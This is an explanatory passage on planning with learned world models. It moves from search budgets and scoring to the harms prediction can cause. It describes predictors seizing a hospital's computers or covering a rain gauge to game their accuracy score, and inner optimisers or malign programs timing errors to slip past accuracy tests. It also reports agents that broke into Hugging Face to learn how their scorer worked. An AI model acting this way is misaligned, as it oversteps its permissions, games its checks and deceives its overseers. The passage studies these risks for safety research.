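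The model's errors grew as it predicted further ahead. On Finger, the squared error in the predicted state rose from 1.4 after 5 steps to 11.6 after 20. The model was trained on sequences of only 8 steps, so a 20-step plan required predictions well beyond that length. Prediction error may not be the whole explanation, because a longer plan is also harder to find. If half of all random actions are acceptable at each step, one random plan in 64 is acceptable over 6 steps, but only about one in a million over 20. The planner drew 128 plans per round at either length. Under a fixed time budget, it could have drawn only about 38 at 20 steps, so the results probably understate the harm from looking further ahead.

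### When the search misses good plans

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, tested whether a perfect predictor would fix a failing planner. They ran LeWorldModel with a CEM planner, using the usual 30 rounds of 300 plans and scoring each plan by its predicted distance from the goal's embedding. They then replaced the learned predictor with the simulator's true dynamics and kept the rest of the planner unchanged.

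Over 600 episodes per task, removing prediction error changed the success rate in the two-room navigation task from 87.7% to 85.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, success rose from 66.2% to 76.8%. Prediction error therefore caused some of the cube failures, but nearly a quarter of episodes still failed without it. In 86 of the 87 two-room failures without prediction error, and 127 of the 139 cube failures, none of the recorded candidate plans would have reached the goal.

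Improving the plans that a random search proposes can raise its chance of success more than drawing thirty times as many plans. If a fraction *p* of random plans succeed, the chance that *n* independent draws include at least one successful plan is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1/10,000, 300 draws include a successful plan 3% of the time, and 9,000 draws do so 59% of the time. If better proposals raise *p* to 1/100, 300 draws include one 95% of the time.

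Gao and colleagues therefore started the search near a plan retrieved from 3,000 recorded demonstrations. They also trained a second model to estimate whether a plan resembles those that link similar starts and goals, and added its output to the plan's score. A check before planning turns both off where they look unreliable. With the original learned predictor and the same number of candidates, the success rate rose to 99.2% in the two-room task and 94.7% in the cube task. It rose by 2.8 and 0.7 percentage points on two other tasks.

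When a search finds no good candidates, the problem may be the score rather than the size of the search, because CEM moves towards whatever the score favours. In the two-room task, a position just across the wall from the goal can look close to it, although the route goes through a distant door. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a critic, a network that estimates how many steps remain to the goal, and used its estimate as the score instead of the distance between embeddings. The table gives success rates with LeWorldModel. RP1 is their own planner, which also uses the critic.

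| Task | CEM, embedding distance | CEM, critic | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 25 steps away | 84.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Reacher, loose tolerance | 98.7% | 88.0% | 100.0% |
| Reacher, tight tolerance | 80.3% | 63.3% | 95.3% |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0% | 80.0% | 92.7% |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |
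| Rollouts per plan | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9 |

In the two-room task with nearby goals, better starting plans and a better score each removed almost all the failures. Gao and colleagues' experiment shows that the predictor was not the main obstacle there, but not whether the search was weak or the score was misleading. On Reacher, the critic made CEM worse, so a learned score does not always help.

### Doing as well with less search

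Planners in this line of work often use 9,000 rollouts per plan regardless of the task. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many were needed with five world models on up to four tasks each, 16 combinations in all. Its method, SufficientPlan, runs a small budget and the full one on the same practice episodes, from the same starting states. It counts the episodes that only the full budget solves and those that only the small budget solves. If the probability is at least 95% that the small budget lowers the success rate by no more than 2 percentage points, the method accepts it. Otherwise it gathers more episodes, up to 100, or tries the next larger budget.

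The accepted budgets averaged 30% of the full budget. In 14 of the 16 combinations, success on 100 new episodes was at most 2 percentage points below the full planner's. The two larger losses, of 6 and 3 points, were both in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. In one combination, success rose from 85% to 100% with a thirtieth of the search. This may be because longer searches can raise a plan's predicted score without improving the plan, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

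They also found that a shorter search can succeed with different actions. On Push-T, a planner helped by a learned proposal network solved 96% of practice episodes after either 8 or 30 rounds, yet its first planned actions differed in all 100 episodes. It solved two episodes only with 8 rounds and two others only with 30. Requiring agreement with a longer search, as StreamStop did for language models, would have ruled out the 8-round search even though 30 rounds gave no higher success rate.

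The acceptance test is weaker than its 95% threshold suggests. In one run it accepted a budget of 3,300 plans after 20 episodes, when the calculated probability was 0.956, but after all 100 episodes the probability was only 0.510. Checking the results repeatedly gives a budget several chances to pass by luck. The final tests are also too small to confirm a 2-point tolerance for any single combination. If two budgets give different results in 22 of 100 episodes, as happened in one comparison, the difference in success has a standard error of 4.7 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 2,200 episodes. The overall finding is more secure, because average success across the 16 combinations was slightly higher with the smaller budgets.

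Reducing the number of rollouts does not reduce planning time proportionally. In one cube task, evaluating 600 plans instead of 9,000, a fifteenfold reduction, cut planning time only by a factor of about three, from 34.3 to 10.9 seconds per episode. If planning time increases linearly with the number of plans, about 9 seconds per episode do not depend on that number. Li and colleagues found that the planners' code unnecessarily re-encoded the same current image and goal in every search round. Encoding them once cut the time for a 30-round search from 11.5 to 4.7 seconds without changing any choices.

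Sommer and Schilling's RP1 reduces the search much further by learning how to revise a plan. It starts from a plan of zeros and runs one rollout. A small network receives the plan, the critic's score and how small changes to each action would alter that score, and returns a revised plan. After eight revisions and nine rollouts, the agent acts. During training, the network learned which revisions lowered the critic's estimate of the remaining distance.

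RP1 planned 13 times faster than CEM when one planner used the processor, and 67 times faster when 50 shared it. Both speedups are much smaller than the thousandfold reduction in rollouts, because the processor can run many of CEM's rollouts at once, while RP1 must run its rollouts one after another. The thousandfold figure is also generous, because Sommer and Schilling did not test CEM with smaller budgets. Li and colleagues found that CEM with the same world model did as well on the cube task with 1,200 rollouts as with 9,000. Compared with 1,200 rollouts, the reduction would be about 130-fold.

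RP1 does much of its computation before the agent has to act. The network needs new training for every world model and goal distance, and choosing which saved version to use took 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination tested. This is worthwhile for a robot that repeats one kind of task all day, but probably not for an agent that meets each problem once.

### Finding what limits the agent

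These experiments suggest a method for dividing a time budget. Before giving any part of the agent more time, the designer changes one part, holds the others fixed and measures the quality of the resulting decisions. Halving and doubling the number of candidates tests the search. Varying the look-ahead tests the horizon, preferably with a second run in which the number of candidates grows as well. In a simulator, the designer can also test the predictor by replacing it with the true dynamics. The part that limits decision quality varies from system to system. Using the true dynamics did not improve Gao and colleagues' two-room planner, while errors in the learned scoring limited Pandya's block-pushing planner.

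A designer without a perfect simulator can use plans known to have worked to check whether a bad choice came from the search or from how plans are scored. Suppose the agent chose a bad plan, and a good one for the same situation is on record. If the agent's predictor and utility function score the good plan higher than the chosen one, the search failed to find it, and more candidates or better proposals could help. If they score it lower, the agent would probably still reject it after a larger search, and the fault lies in the prediction, the look-ahead or the utility function.

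Improving one part of the system can change which part most needs work next. In the cube task, Gao and colleagues gained more from better proposals than from perfect prediction. Sommer and Schilling, with a stronger planner, found failures in which the world model predicted that the cube would stick to the gripper even though the gripper had missed it. More search cannot correct that error, so they collected episodes from the planner's attempts, trained the world model further on them and then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other world model they tested.

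Changing one part at a time can also hide an improvement that needs two changes together. For example, a longer look-ahead may be useless with 128 candidates but valuable with 1,000.

### From control tasks to open-ended decisions

The numbers from these experiments do not generalize well. With LeWorldModel alone, Li and colleagues' method accepted 13% of the full budget for the cube task and 80% for Reacher. If the right budget differs that much between two small robot tasks, neither figure is much help in managing a reservoir for a season. The best look-ahead of 6 to 14 steps is also of little help there, because a step in these simulations is a brief movement of a motor.

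The tasks also share features that make planning easier to study. An action is a short list of numbers, so random variation around a plan produces other sensible plans. Random changes to a contract or an email mostly produce nonsense, so an agent that writes such documents depends even more on the source of its candidates. Success in the simulations is clear within seconds, and researchers can restart the same episode as often as they like. The result of a decision about a town's water supply may take months to appear, and nobody can rerun the season with a different search budget.

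The square-root law and the multiplication of computing times apply to any agent that averages independent rollouts. The method of replacing one part at a time also applies to other agents. DeLLMa tested uniform forecasts in this way, and the result suggests that longer forecasting would have been a poor use of GPT-4's time on the farming problems.

Calibrating a time budget on past episodes is least reliable where mistakes do the most harm. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is reasonable for pushing blocks, but it would allow two extra dam failures in every hundred storms. A designer would need about 3,000 representative trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that decisions made with a smaller budget fail less than once in 1,000.

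## Harm done in the course of predicting

Computing the scores of an agent's candidate actions has its own effects on the world, which the expected-utility formula leaves out. The computation uses time, electricity and hardware, and a predictor with access to the outside world may search, measure or experiment while it runs. The value of computation does include a penalty for computing, but designers usually count only delay or tokens in it.

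Suppose the reservoir agent has its noon forecast of 0.30, and its predictor can take over the town hospital's computers to run a longer weather simulation. As in the earlier example, the longer run would raise the expected utility of the gate decision from 70 to 86. If taking the computers does 30 points of harm, the town ends up with 56 points on average, 14 fewer than if the agent had held at noon.

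A utility function that counts this harm in full does not prevent it. By the time the agent scores the gate settings, the hospital has already lost its computers, so every possible world it scores includes the same damage. If the longer run returns a forecast of 0.7, the damage lowers the score for opening from 78 to 48, for half-opening from 63 to 33, and for holding from 30 to 0. The ranking stays the same, and the agent never compares these worlds with one in which the hospital kept its computers.

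A predictor built only for accuracy may also do harm to get information that the agent can't use. It would take the computers for any run that made its forecast more accurate, even if the run could not change which gate setting the agent chooses.

### Predictors that act

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. One of his examples of a possible final goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi indefinitely. That task never ends, so more hardware always helps. Bostrom later described a machine that has to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and converts the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

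In these cases the machine's final goal is to find the answer, so its own utility function favors seizing hardware. The same is true of a predictor if its design rewards accuracy and lets it act. Such a predictor is a second agent inside the first, with accuracy as its utility function, and the value the outer agent places on the town doesn't affect what it does. The thesis doesn't show that every predictor will behave like this. A weather model that runs for a fixed number of steps cannot work out that more computers would help, and has no means of getting them.

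Hibbard objects to describing such behaviour as a "drive" or an "instrumental goal". His 2012 conference paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* calls it an *unintended instrumental action*. In his framework an agent has only a utility function, a model of its environment and the actions it chooses. It will take computers from people if doing so raises its expected utility, and otherwise it won't. Hibbard's later book gives the example of a chess machine that dismantles infrastructure and human bodies to build more circuits, because its instructions mention only chess.

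Hibbard's remedy for an agent that acts in the world is a utility function that increases with people's health and well-being. Building it requires an accurate account of what people value, which Hibbard doubts people can write down. He expects statistical learning to do better, as it did in machine translation, but only if the learning system is powerful. Such a system may not be safe until it knows what people value, so he divides the work between two stages.

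### A first stage that only learns

The first stage, which Hibbard labels π6, learns a model of the world from a finite history of actions and observations and reports it. It considers programs that use a limited amount of memory and may include random choices. A program *q* of ℓ(*q*) bits gets a prior weight of 4^(−ℓ(*q*)). There are 2^*n* programs of *n* bits, so together they weigh 2^(−*n*), and the total over all lengths from 1 upwards is 1. Given a history *h*, the learner returns the program with the highest value of

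P(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−ℓ(*q*)),

where P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* produces the observations in *h* in response to the actions.

Hibbard proves that a computer can find this program in finite time. One possible program is a table that lists the past observations and prints them in order. It gives the history probability 1, so if it is *n* bits long, it scores 4^(−*n*). Any program longer than *n* bits scores less, because its weight is smaller and it cannot give the history a probability above 1. The learner therefore needs to check only programs of up to *n* bits. Because these programs have limited memory, the learner can tell whether each one will ever finish, which is impossible for programs in general.

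One of Hibbard's examples is a history with the observations 1, 0, 1. A program that prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. If that program is 9 bits long and the table is 12 bits long, the program's score is about 8 times the table's (0.128 × 4³). The search can then stop after the 8,190 programs of 1 to 12 bits.

A finite search can still be too long to carry out. If the table has 1,000 bits, the learner must check about 10^301 programs. In a companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, Hibbard says it would be useful to find versions that a real computer could run.

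Returning a single program also gives up the hedging that Solomonoff's mixture provides. In the earlier example with a 3-bit and a 4-bit program, Hibbard's learner would return only the 3-bit one, and the agent would hold. After one night of heavy rain, the 4-bit program would score slightly higher, and the forecast would jump from 0.2 to 0.9.

Hibbard's second proposition, the safety result, states that the learner will report its model accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions. The quantity the learner maximises depends only on the history and the program. The history is complete before the search begins, so the learner cannot change it and can get a higher value only by finding a better program. The learner also does not predict what will happen after it reports, so it cannot choose a report for its effects. Hibbard admits that the result may seem obvious but thinks it worth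 proving because unintended behaviour can be subtle.

The paper won a prize for AI safety at the conference. Hibbard (2019), in *“Human Compatible” and “Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors”*, compares it with Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI and writes that the paper has since been largely forgotten.

### What changes when the predictor has tools

The proof assumes a completed history. A predictor that can search the web or read new sensors while it works adds to its own history, and its choices determine what it adds. It can therefore also increase the quantity it maximises by making the history easier to explain. Suppose it records heavy or light rain on 100 nights, and each night independently has a 45% chance of heavy rain. Even the correct program typically gives such a record a probability of only about 2^(−99). If the predictor covers the rain gauge, a very short program can give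 the resulting record a probability of 1. A predictor that was free to act and searched for the highest score would therefore have a reason to cover the gauge.

Hibbard also assumes that reporting is the learner's only action. If a predictor can use tools, every query or experiment is another action. To choose useful ones, it has to forecast what each will return, so it predicts the effects of its own behaviour, which the learner in the proof never does. The proof also treats the search as pure mathematics on an existing machine. An exhaustive search has no step at which it could request more hardware, but a practical program that manages its own computing resources may have such a step.

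To model the world accurately, the learner needs a history that shows what actions lead to, but it must not act itself. Hibbard therefore assumes that many safe, human-level AI agents act in its place and talk with every person while the learner watches. This is the most demanding assumption, because such agents are much of what a designer would hope to get from the method. Records of human behaviour could partly replace them, but a predictor may mistake people's habits for the effects of their actions, as it did with the reservoir operator's records.

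Watching everyone can itself be harmful, but the learner doesn't weigh this harm because its designers decide how long it observes. Hibbard calls the design in his book "collectivist and intrusive" and notes that it goes against his own political instincts.

None of this invalidates the proof, which holds for a sealed learner with a fixed history. The design is also less restrictive than its first stage suggests, because the second stage acts in the world and regularly learns a new model from its growing history. To get more data, it must choose an action that provides them, and that action must pass the same utility test as any other. The lesson for designers is to move a predictor's tools out of the predictor and add their use to the agent's list of candidate actions.

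### The dispute over tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar proposal in 2012 without the mathematics. He suggested building powerful AI as a tool that would calculate the action that best serves a given aim and show people the result. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car. The tool would calculate from an existing set of data, so its history would be complete, like that of Hibbard's learner.

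Yudkowsky and, later, the essayist Gwern Branwen replied that calculating well already involves choosing, because a system with limited time must decide which computations to run and which facts to look up. A system that makes these choices well will give better answers, so people who want good answers will turn their tools into agents.

*Tools versus agents* accepts that a tool works very well for finding a route between two towns, but argues that an agent is much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments. It adds that a tool's plans may favour its own continued use, even if the tool has no preferences of its own. A plan will often work better if the tool supervises it, so a tool that ranks plans by how well they work will rank those that bring people back for more advice more highly.

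The critics are right that prediction involves choices, but some of these choices have wider effects than others. MC-AIXI-CTW used its early rollouts to decide which actions to simulate next, and this choice affected nothing outside its own processor. A web search affects other people's computers, and an experiment may affect people directly. Karnofsky's tool could therefore be free to choose its computations as long as it worked on a fixed machine with fixed data.

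How much an agent loses under that restriction depends on what the predictor is missing. If the longer weather run were harmless, an agent that could not use it would lose 16 points of expected utility. For a route between two towns, the loss may be close to zero. For a new medicine whose effects nobody has measured, the tool could do little until somebody ran an experiment. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest as a prediction about incentives, because the loss is largest on the problems people most want help with.

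An incident in July 2026 illustrates how seeking information can do harm. During a test of their hacking abilities, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attack that lasted several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research. METR found that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to understand how the program that scored them worked, and not to steal the answers. The case does not test a design like Hibbard's, because these agents have no separate predictor and the same model reasons, gathers information and acts.

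### People inside the prediction

A predictor without tools or outside connections could still do harm if its computation contains someone who can suffer. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates* raised this possibility. To predict what people will do, a very powerful predictor might simulate their minds in such detail that the simulations are conscious. The simulations might suffer, and the predictor would end their existence as soon as it finished the prediction.

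Alex Altair's *Computation Hazards*, a summary of discussions on the web forum LessWrong, treats this case as one kind of *computation hazard*, which Altair defines as a large negative consequence that may arise merely from vast amounts of computation. He gives the example of an innocent question, what a certain engineer will do if offered a contract, which might be easiest to answer by simulating the engineer's mind. Altair also counts self-fulfilling predictions and simulated agents with their own goals, which work by affecting the world outside the computation. One commenter objected that these have little in common with simulated suffering, and Altair conceded that his category might not be a natural one.

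An agent that decides by prediction could simulate a very large number of people. Suppose the town below the reservoir has 10,000 residents, and the agent uses 9,000 rollouts for one decision, as the robot planners described earlier did. If every rollout simulated every resident in full, the agent would simulate 90 million person-evenings to make that decision.

Many of those evenings would be terrible, because the agent has to simulate bad actions to find out that they are bad. At a 0.45 chance of heavy rain, 1,000 rollouts of holding the gate would include about 450 disasters. The agent would then open the gate, and the real town would be safe. The utility function scores what happens to the real residents, so the agent would treat what happens to the simulated ones only as evidence about which action to choose.

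A predictor usually has good reason to avoid so much detail. The reservoir agent could forecast the water level it needs without simulating any residents. A record of how often the engineer accepts similar contracts may be enough to predict his decision. Detail also takes computing time that the agent could spend on more rollouts. LeWorldModel's embedding describes a whole scene in 192 numbers, which are too few to represent a mind. The hazard becomes plausible when the decision depends on how particular people would think in a new situation and the predictor has the data and time to model them closely.

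Hibbard's second stage is such a case. To calculate utilities, the agent asks each modelled person to rate large numbers of possible histories on a scale from 0 to 1. In a more elaborate version, a modelled person explores a possible future through simulated sight and sound before rating it. These ratings are useful only if the models respond much as the real people would. The design that keeps the learner from acting in the world therefore depends on very detailed models of people, and Hibbard's proof does not cover what happens inside those models.

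### How large a computation would have to be

Altair also argues that a larger computation is more likely to include a harmful algorithm, because large computations tend to run many different algorithms and some of these are harmful. His extreme case is Solomonoff's predictor, which runs every program and would therefore run every possible simulation of a person.

A commenter replied that no physical computer could come close. There are about 10^90 programs of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a blind search would never get beyond very short programs. The commenter expected any dangerous short programs to run for a very long time, and practical approximations avoid such programs. AIXItl's time limit would cut them off, and a speed prior would give them very little weight. Altair agreed that running most algorithms is unrealistic and said he had included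 the case mainly for completeness.

The objection doesn't apply to the engineer's case. A predictor that models one person from data about him isn't searching blindly, so it doesn't need 10^90 attempts to arrive at something like a mind. Altair also thought that all AI systems of his time were clearly too simple to be hazardous, but he wrote that in 2012, before large language models existed, so it is little evidence about current systems.

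### Filtering out persons

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes a filter called a *nonperson predicate*. It examines a program before the predictor runs it and returns 0 only if the program is certainly not a person. The predictor may run only programs that get a 0. The filter may reject any number of harmless programs.

Some programs are easy to clear, such as one that squares the numbers from 1 to 100. A filter that rejected everything would also be safe, but it would leave the agent without a predictor. A useful filter has to pass models that can predict human behaviour but reject any so accurate that they are human themselves. Nobody knows where that boundary lies or whether it is sharp. One commenter thought that sentience comes in degrees and that almost no system has exactly none. If so, the designer would have to choose a threshold and justify it.

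Altair mentions a simple check that rejects any program containing a structure equivalent to the human genome. This check would be easy to write but would miss a simulation that copied the engineer's mind without his DNA. A more thorough filter might have to run parts of a program to see what they do, or build a model of a person for comparison. Either step could create the person the filter is meant to exclude. Altair suspects that building a good filter may be as hard as making AI safe in general.

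The theory of computation poses another difficulty, because no method can decide for every program whether it will ever do some particular thing, such as enter a state of suffering. A filter can avoid this problem by rejecting any program it is unsure about, and the question is decidable in principle for programs with limited memory and time. But a commenter pointed out that a cautious filter might reject so many programs that it crippled the agent, or need more computing power than the programs it checks.

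Another commenter proposed letting the simulated people exist but blocking their suffering, as drugs can do for real patients. In a condition called pain asymbolia, people notice pain without being distressed by it. Someone replied that an accurate prediction may depend on the distress. A simulated resident who doesn't mind the flood may not run from it, and the forecast of how many people escape would then be wrong.

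### Whether simulating adds suffering

Some commenters doubted that a simulation creates anyone. One of them, Viliam Bur, compared simulating a universe to looking through a window at something that exists anyway. Closing the window would not help the people on the other side. Another argued from mathematics that a program and its input determine everything that happens to a simulated person, including every feeling, so these facts hold whether or not anybody runs the program.

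Viliam Bur also asked how the alternative view would count simulations. Running a program a thousand times may or may not create a thousand times the suffering. The same question arises for a program that runs once but stores its data on a thousand disks, and for one that somebody writes but never runs.

The window argument seems too broad, because it could excuse harm to real people too. If the real world also follows computable laws, the suffering of real people is equally a mathematical consequence of those laws and a starting state. By the same reasoning, causing it would only be a way of looking at it. Someone who rejects that conclusion for real people needs a further reason to accept it for simulated ones.

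Another objection is that even if simulated people count, some of them would be happy. On this view, the designer should prevent suffering lives and welcome happy ones, even short ones. Others in the discussion gave more weight to the predictor's deletion of these people once they are no longer useful. The disagreement is partly about population ethics, the study of whether and when it is good to create new lives. But an agent whose job is to avoid disasters would simulate many disasters, so a designer could not assume that happy lives would outnumber miserable ones.

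### Comparing the safeguards

Each available safeguard covers only part of the problem:

| Safeguard | Harm from steps outside the computer | Harm to simulated people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed computing power | prevents the seizure of hardware, but not searches or experiments | limits how many there can be and in how much detail | less accurate forecasts |
| No tools during prediction | prevents searches and experiments as well | no effect | the predictor must work with the data it has |
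| Scoring the prediction's side effects | allows only steps that seem worth their harm | helps only if the utility function counts simulated people | an extra forecast for each step |
| Nonperson filter | no effect | prevents it if the filter is right | nobody knows how to build a good one |

The first two safeguards are simple enough to enforce from outside, by limiting the hardware and removing network connections, but they work only as long as the predictor cannot get around the limits. A sealed predictor can also still affect the world, though only through its report. For a system that tests AI agents in a simulated world, Hibbard requires every simulation to finish before anyone looks at it, and gives the simulated agent no utility from anything that happens afterward. The agent therefore gains nothing by offering the observers a bribe. Hibbard does not claim to have fully resolved the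 problem, and he thinks the greatest risk is that users will be tempted to let the system act on their behalf.

Scoring the side effects of prediction comes closest to repairing the formula. The agent adds "use the hospital's computers, then set the gate" to its list of candidate actions. This option scores 86 − 30 = 56, so the agent rejects it and holds, which scores 70. If the harm were only 5 points, the option would score 81, and the agent would take it and gain 11 points over holding, which a ban on tools would have prevented.

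If the predictor may act in the world to forecast the harm, those actions may themselves do harm. The designer can stop this regress by combining safeguards. A sealed predictor with a fixed time budget scores each proposed search or experiment, the agent carries out the ones that pass, and the predictor runs again with the new data. The sealed predictor may still be wrong about what an experiment would disturb. If the agent chooses among many experiments, it will favour those whose harm the predictor has underestimated, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

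The agent can estimate the scale of possible harm to simulated people before it runs anything, because it knows how many rollouts it plans and how many people each would contain. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the simulated residents were conscious, the 90 million person-evenings would still amount to an expected 90 evenings of real experience per decision. Nobody knows the right probability, but a designer who puts it above zero has a reason to choose the least detailed predictor that still gets the decision right. A coarser predictor will usually be faster as well.

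## When the predictor contains a process with its own goals

An agent's utility function does not affect the probabilities its predictor returns. A process inside the predictor that can shift those probabilities can therefore change the agent's choice, even when the utility function is exactly what the designer intended.

Suppose the true chance of heavy rain is 0.30 every night, and the reservoir agent's predictor returns 0.30 on 999 nights out of 1,000. On the remaining night it returns 0.45, and the agent opens the gate, although holding is worth 8 points more. The expected squared error for that night rises from 0.21 to 0.2325, but the average over the 1,000 nights rises only to 0.2100225. Chance alone makes that average vary by about 0.006 from one set of 1,000 nights to another, which is over 250 times the increase, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the change.

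An accidental error of the same size would do the same harm, but a process with a goal could time its errors for the nights when they serve that goal. Such a process might be a program in Solomonoff's mixture that contains reasoning beings, or a search that training produced inside a neural network. A predictor with no goals of its own can also pass on the influence of another AI whose behaviour it predicts accurately.

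### Reasoners inside simple programs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that reasoning beings could manipulate Solomonoff's predictor from inside its hypotheses. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail. It depends on five premises:

1. Solomonoff's predictor weights programs by their length and ignores their running time. A short program that simulates an entire universe therefore counts as simple.
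2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these simple universes.
3. Some of the inhabitants work out the laws of their universe and realise that a predictor elsewhere may be using its output.
4. They want to influence decisions in other universes, and they can control the part of their own universe that the program prints.
5. They can make this output match the predictor's data well enough to keep a substantial weight until an important decision, and then change it to suit their aims.

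An example from Xu makes it more plausible that the shortest program might take such a detour. Xu imagines a version of Python that deletes every character of code that does not appear ten times in a row. Text in quotation marks is exempt, and Python's exec command runs text as code. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is therefore to write exec with each letter repeated ten times, then put the rest of the program in quotation marks as ordinary Python. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts our data might simulate another universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

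Xu roughly estimates the length using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a method of reading out one cell might together take 16 bytes. The estimate for the starting pattern is a guess, because nobody has found a pattern that produces intelligent life. Xu's range for such universes is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The observations that single out one important decision based on Solomonoff's predictor would contain at least a million bytes. Any program that accounts for them must therefore be long, and the description of the universe would be a very small part of it.

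The inhabitants can also concentrate on the predictors most worth influencing. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the predictor that gives the inhabitants a large weight, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. By ignoring all other cases, they could match these 10^9 to 10^12 times as often, which would help them as much as shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

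Malign programs would not need most of the weight to change a decision. If the honest programs forecast heavy rain with probability 0.30, malign programs with just over one-seventh of the weight can raise the mixture's forecast above 0.40 by predicting heavy rain with certainty, and the agent then opens the gate. If the rain turns out light, these programs lose all their weight. Malign programs with half the weight could avoid this by forecasting 0.60. That would raise the mixture's forecast to 0.45, and their share would fall only to 36% after light rain and rise to 67% after heavy rain.

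### Objections to the malign-prior argument

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to manipulation need not be longer than one that never switches, because nobody has to write the switch into the program. The inhabitants decide to predict well first and manipulate later, and this decision follows from the laws and starting pattern that the program already contains.

Manipulation might also require too much computing power, since the inhabitants would have to simulate other universes to learn which decisions to influence. Or the efforts of many civilisations with different aims might cancel out. Xu answers that some universes may have spare computing power, and that the simplest one may have far more weight than its rivals. Civilisations with equal weight could also take turns at random. If 100 of them each had a 1% chance of acting, each could expect about a hundredth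 of the influence.

Cohen and Hutter raise a deeper objection in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. The inhabitants do not know which world is using the predictor, so they have to choose at random among worlds that seem important and easy to exploit. A program could instead draw from the same distribution of worlds directly, without simulating anybody. Suppose it takes *d* bits to describe this distribution, *u* bits to describe a universe whose inhabitants use it, and *k* bits to pick out our world and the place in it where the data come from. The direct program then takes *d* + *k* bits, and the one with inhabitants takes *u* + *k*. The difficulty of locating the data adds the same *k* bits to both, so it gives the inhabitants no advantage over the direct program. Christiano had used this difficulty to suggest that there could be a shorter program than the honest one.

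The argument depends on whether *d* or *u* is smaller. Cohen and Hutter think *d* is much smaller, partly because intelligent beings might not adopt such a resource-intensive scheme when they could never verify that it worked. A defender of the argument can reply that "important and easy to exploit" is hard to define in code, whereas a simple universe might produce beings who work out what it means. Nobody has calculated either number. Cohen and Hutter add that if *u* were smaller, people should also believe that some hidden intelligence is feeding them their observations.

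*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously after first rejecting it. Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its prior allows that its data could come from the inside of a star, so an honest program needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to a decision-maker. A civilisation that wants to influence decisions would simulate only decision-makers, so a program containing that civilisation can omit most of those bits.

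Wyeth still guesses that the predictor is probably not malign in practice. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about other universes. The hypothesis that they will intervene also loses weight whenever they could have intervened and did not. If it assigns a 10% chance to intervention at each important moment, 20 such moments without intervention reduce its weight relative to the honest hypothesis by 88%. That helps less if the decision that matters comes early.

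The argument therefore identifies a possible weakness in Solomonoff's predictor but doesn't establish how much weight malign programs would have. No computer can run that predictor, but a review published with Xu's post argues that the weakness is more general. According to the review, a predictor needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what simulators elsewhere might want. A powerful neural network could have all three without simulating a universe in detail.

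### Whether a speed prior helps

A speed prior penalises slow programs, and a universe has to run for a very long time before its inhabitants can predict anything. Under the 2016 variant described earlier, a program that takes 10^30 times as long as another gets about 100 bits less weight, which is much more than the 30 to 40 bits that the inhabitants gain, on Xu's figures, by concentrating on important cases. A speed prior should therefore help against simulated civilisations, unless some of them evolve and reason very quickly.

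It also penalises honest simulations of our own universe. The remaining programs use shortcuts, and one shortcut might be to search for a better predictor and then run it. Xu reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that even a fast program may contain a slower process of this kind. The search may take extra time to find a very fast predictor, because running that predictor can save more time than the search added. The predictor it finds could have a goal of its own.

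Guarantees that limit total error don't rule out deliberate errors either. In a discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter pointed out that a mixture of programs with limited length and running time makes few errors in total if it includes a good predictor. Another replied that a program with a goal can also stay within the limit and choose when to be wrong. In the earlier example, Solomonoff's predictor had a limit of about 350 plus a constant. Moving a forecast from 0.30 to 0.45 uses 0.0225 of this, so the limit leaves room for more than 15,000 such errors, though it doesn't show that any will happen.

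### Goals that training might produce

Engineers usually get a predictor by training a neural network, and the worry then does not depend on other universes. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes this version of it. An *inner optimiser*, or mesa-optimiser, is a process inside the predictor that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. Training favours networks that predict well on the training data. A network could predict well because its goal happens to agree with accuracy on those data, and then behave differently elsewhere. It could also predict well because it recognises that it is in training and that errors would lead to changes in its goal.

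In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski (2021) argues that the central difficulty is the lack of any proof that a predictor won't contain a process with its own goals. A rich enough set of possible networks includes some with harmful inner optimisers. Training narrows the set to networks that score well, and some of the harmful ones will score well too. This reasoning shows that training could produce a harmful network, but not how likely that is.

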